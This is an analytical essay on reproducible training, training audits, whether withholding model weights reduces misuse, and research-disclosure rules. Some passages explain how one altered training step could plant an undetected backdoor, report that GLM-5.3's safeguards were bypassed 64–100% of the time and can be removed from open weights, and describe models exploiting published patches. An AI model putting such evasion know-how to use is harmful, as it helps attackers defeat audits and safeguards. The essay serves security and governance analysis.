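Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference because each step starts with the weights from the previous step. A difference in the last digit at step 10 affects every later step. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that two runs of the same configuration, differing only in effects this small, can produce meaningfully different models. During training, when the software calculates how each weight should change, several cores may also add to the same running total in the order they finish, which can vary between runs.

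*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek removed these races for a model with 1.6 trillion weights, which it trained on 33 trillion tokens. Each group of cores writes to its own storage, and the software then combines the results in a fixed order. DeepSeek also made its operations batch-invariant, which meant replacing Nvidia's standard matrix library with its own. For attention, the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones, it wrote two routines that add in the same order, one for full batches and one for leftovers.

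DeepSeek wanted determinism so that if training suddenly goes wrong, engineers can rerun it, reproduce the fault and look for the cause. The company calls the overall overhead "minimal" and the overhead of batch-invariant answering "negligible", but it gives no total percentage. This is still good evidence that determinism is practical for a company at very large scale, since a developer that spends heavily on computing would be unlikely to accept a large slowdown for easier debugging. However, determinism guarantees the same result only on the same machines and software. Outsiders with other chips may get different results, and they don't have DeepSeek's training text.

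### Open-1B

Bitwise reproducibility is a stricter requirement because different hardware must produce identical bits. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, released in September, whose entire pretraining run is meant to meet this requirement. All nine authors work for Gensyn, which owns the software behind the method, so they have an interest in the method's success.

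Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 processors. Training took 80,957 steps and about a month. Gensyn released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step and a program for replaying individual steps on consumer Nvidia cards, Apple chips or an ordinary PC's CPU.

Its library of arithmetic operations, RepOps, removes the differences between these chips' results by doing every sum in one fixed order, even on a chip that could work faster in another order.

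Chips also differ in how they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*. Some round once at the end, while others round the product and then round the sum. In a three-digit format, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 if the chip rounds once, but 0 if it first rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51. Compilers, the programs that translate code for each chip, choose whichever method seems better, so RepOps overrides them and always rounds twice.

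Numbers extremely close to zero cause another discrepancy. Apple's graphics processors replace them with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. RepOps makes every chip replace them with zero, because all the machines have to work within the strictest limitation.

Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights, but the same seed produces different sequences on different chips. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the thousandth number is the same on a laptop and a cluster, regardless of how each divides the work.

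The training text must also arrive in the same order. Ordinary training software distributes text differently depending on the number of processors. Gensyn used the seed to arrange all the text into one queue of passages, so adding or removing processors changes which processor handles a passage but not which step uses it. During most of the run, each step used 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens. A single computer can replay a step by processing its passages one group at a time.

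The computer must also combine the results as the cluster did. In the original run, the eight processors in each machine added up their proposed changes to the weights in a fixed order, and the six machines then combined their totals in a fixed pattern of pairs. The replay program does the same additions one after another. To calculate averages, some chips divide by 6 while others multiply by a rounded value of 1/6, so Gensyn made them all multiply.

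At every training step, Gensyn recorded a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the text, the weights and the other information needed to continue. Changing a single bit would almost certainly change the hash. An auditor starts from a published checkpoint, replays the step with the declared text and compares the hashes. Few people could replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each certify some of the steps until together they cover them all.

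At the speed Gensyn measured on one machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and well over two years to replay the run. A laptop would be much slower. Donaghy and colleagues report no replay times for ordinary hardware and no results from outside auditors, so the collective audit is still a proposal. They also describe RepOps as proprietary. An error in RepOps may produce the same wrong result in the original run and the replay, so a second library, written independently to the same rules, would make the audit more convincing.

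The method made training much slower. On six machines, an optimised version in PyTorch, the most widely used training software, processed 1.136 million tokens a second, while Gensyn's version processed 217,500. Donaghy and colleagues report this roughly fivefold slowdown as the effect of making training reproducible, but it excludes the time spent on hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, Gensyn's version processed 169,400 tokens a second, nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn also saved time by using 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work. With 16-bit arithmetic, which the PyTorch version used, Gensyn's software was about twelve times slower than PyTorch on one machine.

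Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. Open-1B's average benchmark score was 25.4, against 31.9 for Ai2's model. The slowdown will probably shrink. Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all the time spent on hashing by moving that work to the graphics processors. Yang and colleagues made a compiler enforce a fixed order of addition on two recent Nvidia chips, and 19 of the 27 routines they tested came within 10% of their usual speed. But getting identical results from Nvidia and Apple chips is much harder, and no one has yet shown how to do it for a whole training run without a large slowdown.

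### How much a random audit would catch

Suppose a developer secretly altered 0.1% of the steps, perhaps by adding undeclared text. After the developer publishes the hashes, auditors choose 1,000 steps at random to check. Each check has a 99.9% chance of landing on an unaltered step, so the chance that all 1,000 do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The auditors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered step. They would need about 3,000 checks to raise this to 95%.

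A single altered step is much harder to find. In a run of 100,000 steps, checking 1,000 would give a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require checking 95,000. Checking later steps would not reveal it, because each starts from the weights the previous step produced and would replay correctly. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. A single step of their own run had room for more than a thousand examples.

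Random checks also require replaying more steps than the ones selected, because Gensyn published hashes for every step but checkpoints only for every hundredth. An auditor who picks step 150 has to start from the checkpoint at step 100 and replay every step in between. Replaying complete stretches of 100 steps would be more efficient, and ten of them would take a single H100 about ten days. But if the developer had put all its altered steps into one of the run's roughly 810 stretches, ten randomly chosen stretches would include it only about 1% of the time. If it had scattered 81 altered steps across 81 stretches, the chance of catching at least one would be about 65%.

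When an auditor finds a mismatch, exact replay lets anyone repeat the failed check and rules out rounding as the developer's explanation.

### Earlier ways to check training

Before Open-1B, researchers designed audits that tolerate small differences between machines. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was designed to let developers prove that they had trained a model, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen it. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings. A verifier repeats some of the steps and compares the results with the log.

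*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) formally states that the log is valid if *d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε for every step *i*. Here θᵢ is the set of weights at step *i*, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ) is the result of training it on the data *x*ᵢ, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the permitted error. With ε = 0, the weights must match exactly, as they do in Open-1B.

To forge such a log, a thief need only produce checkpoints that pass the test. Jia and colleagues argued that forgery would save no computation, because working backwards from the final weights to a plausible starting point takes at least as much as training. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to make false proofs with little computation. Any tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding differences also leaves a dishonest developer some room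 to cheat.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on proving which data a model was trained on. Under its scheme, the developer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The verifier also relies on models temporarily overfitting to text they have just seen. A checkpoint that is supposed to come soon after a certain passage should predict that passage unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may have left the passage out. In tests, the scheme caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning.

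This second method could be useful for models whose developers find bitwise reproducibility impractical. It is better at finding large omissions or additions than a handful of malicious examples, the weakness that Donaghy and colleagues criticise. Their criticism applies partly to their own audit, since checking a sample of steps also has only some probability of catching a change. Exact matching rules out a small secret change only if auditors replay every step.

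### What an exact repeat proves

A complete and successful replay of training proves that the declared text, code and settings produced these weights. This rules out undeclared training data and gives users the assurance that Hatta wants in place of copyleft, though most scientific claims need much weaker evidence.

The replay does not check the quality of the training text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". The hashes would still match if the declared text contained malicious documents or the answers to a benchmark.

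Donaghy and colleagues overstate what an audit can show when they write that it lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model. The auditor knows what the model read, but a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 2,000 years to read it all, and even then could not reliably predict its effects. Reproducing a model exactly does not show that it is safe either, because an identical copy of a model that can write exploits can write them too.

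Open-1B was also an unusually easy case, because Gensyn used four public collections of text. A company that has no right to republish its training data cannot invite the public to replay its training steps. Researchers have proposed cryptographic methods for proving statistical facts about private data without revealing it, but outsiders would learn much less from such a proof than from the data. The audit also covers only pretraining, not the later stages that train a model to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests.

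Finally, a company could publish a perfect record of one model, with audited weights, and answer users' questions with another. Batch-invariant inference would help detect this if the company disclosed its system prompt and other settings. Anyone with the published weights and the same hardware and software could then send the same question to their own copy and to the company's service at temperature zero, and compare the answers. A single different token would mean that the service differed in some way from its description.

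## Whether withholding reduces misuse

Gensyn took little risk in publishing every part of Open-1B, because the model is too weak to be much use to criminals. Developers of stronger models often say that withholding them prevents harm. How much harm this prevents depends on what the withheld material would add to attackers' abilities, what defenders could do with it, and how soon attackers could get an equivalent elsewhere.

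Suppose that publishing a model's weights would lead to ten extra break-ins a month, that defenders using the same weights would stop four a month, and that a rival will publish a comparable model in five months. Withholding the weights would then prevent (10 − 4) × 5, or 30, break-ins. It would prevent more if defenders spent the five months repairing their systems. But if the weights would help defenders stop more than ten a month, withholding them would lead to more break-ins. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, so both sides of the debate argue from partial evidence.

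### When publication helps defenders more

People who favour publishing AI research often compare it to disclosing software flaws, which security researchers usually do once the developer has had time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds.

They argue that publication most helps attackers who could not have made a discovery themselves but can apply it. A state laboratory that could make the discovery itself gains little from reading about it, and someone who can't follow the paper gains nothing. Defenders gain if they would not otherwise have known about the problem, a remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it without too great a burden.

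A software flaw usually meets these conditions. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system of locks. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a design for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone protect themselves against nuclear weapons.

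Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the lock case, because it exploits social habits rather than faulty code. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software update can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. The defenders may also be large technology companies, which gain less from reading about a discovery they could have made themselves.

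They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the benefits of openness to science or the economy, so their conclusion is not by itself a case for secrecy.

Much of the current worry about misuse concerns hacking, which usually exploits code, so the argument about social habits applies less to hacking than to fraud. But publishing a model that finds flaws differs from publishing a single flaw, because anyone who runs the model can keep using it to find new flaws after each one is fixed.

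### Marginal risk

A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia already explains it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and knowledge. Their method has six steps, which they applied to the automated search for software flaws:

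| Step | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws in software |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them |
| Describe the existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, protect systems in several layers and pay people who report flaws |
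| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with an open-weight model |
| Judge how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, because defenders can use models too and have better access to their own systems |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep having better tools and will use them, and stronger models will not greatly change the balance |

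Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them.

The answer to the fourth step is now much weaker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete working exploits by itself. The evidence comes from a test rather than a real crime, and the team works for Anthropic, a competitor, but it shows an ability that Kapoor and colleagues had no evidence of in 2024. Their assumption that defenders would have better tools held for a while in 2026, partly because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from everyone except selected defenders. The low marginal risk of open-weight models can thus depend on another developer's decision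 to keep a stronger model closed.

Most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). OpenAI did make this comparison in August 2025, before releasing its two open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI finetuned one of these models to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. The comparison with open-weight models is more useful, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and revoke their access.

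Even a proper comparison can mislead if every developer compares its model with the last release. Ten releases that are each 10% more capable than the one before end with a model 2.6 times as capable, although no developer added much. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. That is the right question for a government writing a rule, but a single company can't make its rivals wait, so it has to consider what they are likely to release. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows either comparison, but analysts have to say which one they are using.

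Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release.

### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

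Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of similar size in August, partly to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, reports that a student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI conceded that once it had described the model and released the smaller versions, people who were determined enough could build the larger ones.

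OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly soon after the announcement and by people with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse. It warned that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

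The monitoring of GPT-2 can't quite prove that the fear of misuse was foolish, as people sometimes claim, because for most of the period the public had only the smaller versions. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. A more likely reason for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting a language model to write convincing messages consistently still took a lot of human supervision. The delay did give four outside groups time to study the model, including how easily people and software could recognise its text.

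A staged release also fails if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### How far open-weight models lag

If a company withholds its weights today, attackers will probably have to wait until someone else publishes a comparable model. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability, which gives a rough idea of the wait. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Earlier open-weight models were 71 to 130 days behind at launch, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

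Other measurements give longer delays. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

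In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) used Epoch AI's own index and found that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap had widened again.

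All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. Its developer may have had the model for months before then, so the model's abilities may have existed for longer than the lag suggests.

### What a few months buy

Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The partners' findings are the best evidence that a delay can help defenders, though they come from the company that chose the delay. A flaw also remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

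The value of a delay depends heavily on how fast owners repair vulnerable computers. If they repair half of the remaining ones each month, about 3% are still vulnerable after five months (0.5⁵). If they repair only 5% a month, as might happen with old hospital equipment, about 77% are still vulnerable (0.95⁵). A two-week delay does little in either case, leaving about 71% vulnerable at the faster rate and 97% at the slower one.

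Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Better safeguards might have stopped casual users, but anyone with the weights and some skill could have removed them.

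Repairs can help attackers, because developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish a repair's code before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of disclosing software flaws assumes that users get the remedy quickly. Attackers now need less time to exploit a published repair, so developers will have to deliver updates sooner.

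Spending more on tokens can make up for part of the delay. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes how Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models can manage, based on how long each task takes a human expert. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail by about the same time, so they can manage tasks roughly half as long. But when the researchers let one closed model write ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the same doubling rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

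An attacker with an older open-weight model may be able to catch up cheaply in the same way. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens of work on its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models in its comparison. But more tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2 still stalled partway through the attack.

Withholding can't keep malicious users from abilities that open-weight models already have, but the developer of the next closed model can again give defenders a few months' start. Some people nevertheless conclude that withholding is already pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries, which he took to mean that nobody could any longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

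### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer can also publish a model's weights but withhold dangerous knowledge from the model by removing certain documents from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights, filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much text.

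The main weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so connecting a model to a search engine could bypass the filter if the information is online. The team also tested fairly small models, mostly with exam-style questions, which are a limited guide to whether a model could help with real laboratory work.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether filtering still works as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This is encouraging, but their models were far smaller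 than the leading open-weight ones.

Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A developer can remove specialised papers about dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. Filtering also complicates full openness, because a developer that published everything it had removed would be distributing a ready-made collection of dangerous documents.

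### Misuse on record

The clearest harm from open-weight models so far involves images. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight image generators posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with older software, and one automated service had produced more than 100,000 before these models existed. But the new models made it much easier for non-experts to target a particular person, and people had been harmed in several documented cases. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so withholding later versions can't stop people from misusing the ones already released.

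The best-known case of large-scale hacking with a language model involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, says that suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026.

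Keeping Claude's weights secret didn't prevent the 2025 campaign, but it let Anthropic notice the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own computers, there might have been no report. Counting known cases will therefore exaggerate the danger of closed models relative to open-weight ones.

The release of GLM-5.3 tested the most serious predictions. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little seemed to have changed in the month after the release, so even an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster. Later that month companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous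 about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack.

A rise in reported flaws may partly reflect successful defence, since defenders also use AI to look for flaws, often with closed models. To blame an open-weight model for an attack, investigators would need evidence that the attackers had used it and could not have succeeded without it. Two months without a catastrophe are good evidence against the prediction of immediate collapse, but weak evidence about slower harm, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool.

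### Recipes, test results and incident reports

Nearly all this evidence concerns weights, but people often apply it to everything else a company withholds. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different materials help different attackers. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model, code helps those who couldn't write it themselves, and a new scientific idea helps strong teams that were close to finding it themselves.

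Capable students could rebuild GPT-2 from its published description within months, but it was a small model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, so keeping the recipe for such models secret would mainly have delayed companies and states. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones does not measure that delay, because open-weight developers also discover methods themselves and may train on a closed model's answers.

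The evidence on weights is even less relevant to test results. By publishing how often GLM-5.3's safeguards failed, Fasano and colleagues showed attackers which model to choose, but an attacker could have learned this in an afternoon by trying the model. A hospital deciding whether to update its computers sooner could not have learned it as easily. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publishing such a figure should help defenders more than attackers, provided that the testers leave out any technique that still works.

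The evidence on software flaws is the closest guide for incident reports. If an attack works against a closed model, the company can change its service for everyone at once and then publish an account with little danger. But a company can't fix every copy of a model that people have downloaded, so details of an attack that uses such a model may stay useful to attackers for years. Leaving out too much can also hinder defenders. After Anthropic described the 2025 espionage campaign, some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical traces they needed to check whether the same group had entered their own networks.

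## Whether disclosure rules produce disclosure

Researchers and companies often leave out details such as test results and training settings, even though publishing them seldom helps an attacker much. Conferences, journals, standards bodies and governments have written rules to make them disclose more. People mostly comply with the parts of a rule that somebody checks, so they sometimes disclose much less than the rule's writers hoped.

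### Code and checklists at NeurIPS

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, expected, but did not require, authors to provide code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. It also made all authors complete a checklist on matters such as error bars and hyperparameters. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

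The policy probably doesn't explain all of the increase. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, reached 67% in the same year by encouraging authors to submit code and promising to consider its availability when choosing papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven items, including code, data and hardware. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. At NeurIPS, it rose by 5.0 percentage points per year before the checklist and 4.9 afterwards. Across the seven items and five conferences, improvement sped up in only 15 of 35 cases after the rules were introduced, which is consistent with chance.

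This is weaker evidence against checklists than it looks. A share that has already reached 90% can't keep rising by five points a year for long, so slower growth may only mean that few authors were left to persuade. Many researchers also submit to several of these conferences and could have carried the habit of sharing code from one to another. But the figures do show that authors were already sharing code before NeurIPS asked for it.

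Hardware reporting was the exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that named their hardware grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and 11.7 points a year after it. Naming a processor takes one sentence and reveals almost nothing, whereas preparing code for others to use can take days.

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having open code if it mentioned a link, without checking whether the link worked. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, suggests how much difference this can make. In the latest year it covers, a language model detected links to code in 2,734 ICML papers, but training code was available for only 1,317. NeurIPS has also advised authors to include a file listing the software their code needs, but according to *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025), such files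 are no more common there than at ICML or ICLR, a third large conference.

Current rules require authors to fill in a checklist but still don't require them to share code or data. NeurIPS (2026) only encourages authors to upload code. Under its code of ethics, a paper should come with enough information to reproduce the results, which can be a written description. The conference rejects papers unread if they lack a checklist, but answering "No" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection, according to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025). ICML introduced a checklist in 2023. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, requires a checklist in its 2026 papers and makes links to code and data optional.

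### What authors write on the forms

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, has a checklist of 23 questions. Authors who answer "yes" must point to the relevant section of their paper, and those who answer "no" must usually explain why. Normally only the organisers and reviewers see the answers, but EMNLP, one of the ACL's conferences, published them for the papers it accepted in 2025.

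*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 of these checklists. Of the 2,074 explanations for a "no" examined in the main track, 213 were blank and 721 had ten words or fewer, so Jinnath and Zhao judged about 45% inadequate. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions, such as saying that a study had no human participants but that it reported how it recruited them. Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than about ethics, and over half did not discuss any potential risks of their work.

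Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, but word count is a crude way to judge them. "The data are confidential medical records" has six words and is a good reason not to share the data. Authors who don't care about the question would probably just write more words. More worryingly, Jinnath and Zhao also found that some authors cited their paper's "Limitations" section as a discussion of its risks when the section covered only technical shortcomings. A reviewer would have to read the section to notice.

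### A proof and a video

Most papers at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, contain proofs, so readers can check them without code or data. The organisers of the 2027 conference were worried about authors who don't understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce such papers on important open problems, and that their authors may be unable to answer basic questions about the results.

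STOC therefore required a different kind of disclosure. For every paper, an author had to submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

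The conference also names authors during review, posts every submission publicly, limits each person to five papers, and requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The STOC website lists 1,665. The rules may have kept the number from rising further, but it still roughly doubled.

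It is harder to say whether the videos measure understanding. Someone could rehearse an AI-written script without following the proof, and a nervous researcher who fully understands it might give a bad talk. Only the reviewers will see the videos, so outsiders won't be able to judge how fairly the reviewers use them. STOC will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027.

### Two papers in *Nature*

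Journals can refuse to publish a paper until its authors disclose more, but editors don't always use this power. In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. The journal's policy calls for authors to share their code, with exceptions at the editors' discretion. The editors let Google DeepMind publish pseudocode instead, which outlines the program but can't be run. Other scientists could use the model only through a website with a daily limit, and couldn't use it to study most potential drugs.

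Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, said he had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. *Nature*'s editors replied that much research now happens in companies and that they wanted such work to be peer reviewed. They also mentioned concerns about biological misuse. Google DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and released it in November 2024, with the weights available on request to academics for non-commercial work. By then several other teams had begun to build similar models from the published description, which took months and a lot of computation.

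In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights DeepSeek had released that January. R1 was the first major language model to be peer-reviewed by a journal. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published their reports with the company's replies. In response to their questions, DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety tests. It also denied deliberately training R1 on reasoning produced by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some of those models' answers. Reviewers couldn't confirm this account because DeepSeek did not release the training data.

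Google owned a drug-discovery business that could profit from exclusive use of AlphaFold 3, while DeepSeek had already given away R1's weights and could gain credibility by answering questions about the model. A journal that strictly enforced its code policy would get more code from companies like DeepSeek, but it might lose papers like the one on AlphaFold 3.

Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, conference papers with at least one author from industry have documented more of the seven items than purely academic papers, while industry's share of papers has declined from its peak. One explanation they suggest is that companies now publish mainly the work they don't mind opening up. If so, documentation improved partly because companies stopped publishing their more secretive research at the conferences.

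### Recording what an AI system decided

Many journals require researchers to say whether they used AI. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 2026), Trattner argues that journals also need to know which choices the AI shaped. Researchers would keep a short record of these choices as they work. Suppose an AI system advises a medical team to exclude ten patients with unusual results, and the team agrees. Readers would not learn about the exclusion from a sentence at the end of the paper saying that the team "used AI for data analysis". With a record of the decision, another researcher could put the ten patients back and see whether the conclusion changed.

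UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reviewed 547 environmental-science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had rejected. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, a study of preprints, found that a growing share of papers disclose AI use, but that disclosure does not reliably indicate that a paper also shares its code or data.

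A more demanding rule could reduce disclosure. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that an ordinary writing project can involve hundreds of prompts, and that some otherwise honest researchers would rather not mention AI than spend hours collecting them. Some researchers already leave it out. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it.

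Trattner's proposal avoids much of this burden, because researchers would note only decisions and would do so while they still remembered them. But an editor reading the record would have no way to tell whether a researcher had left out a decision.

### Cards and definitions

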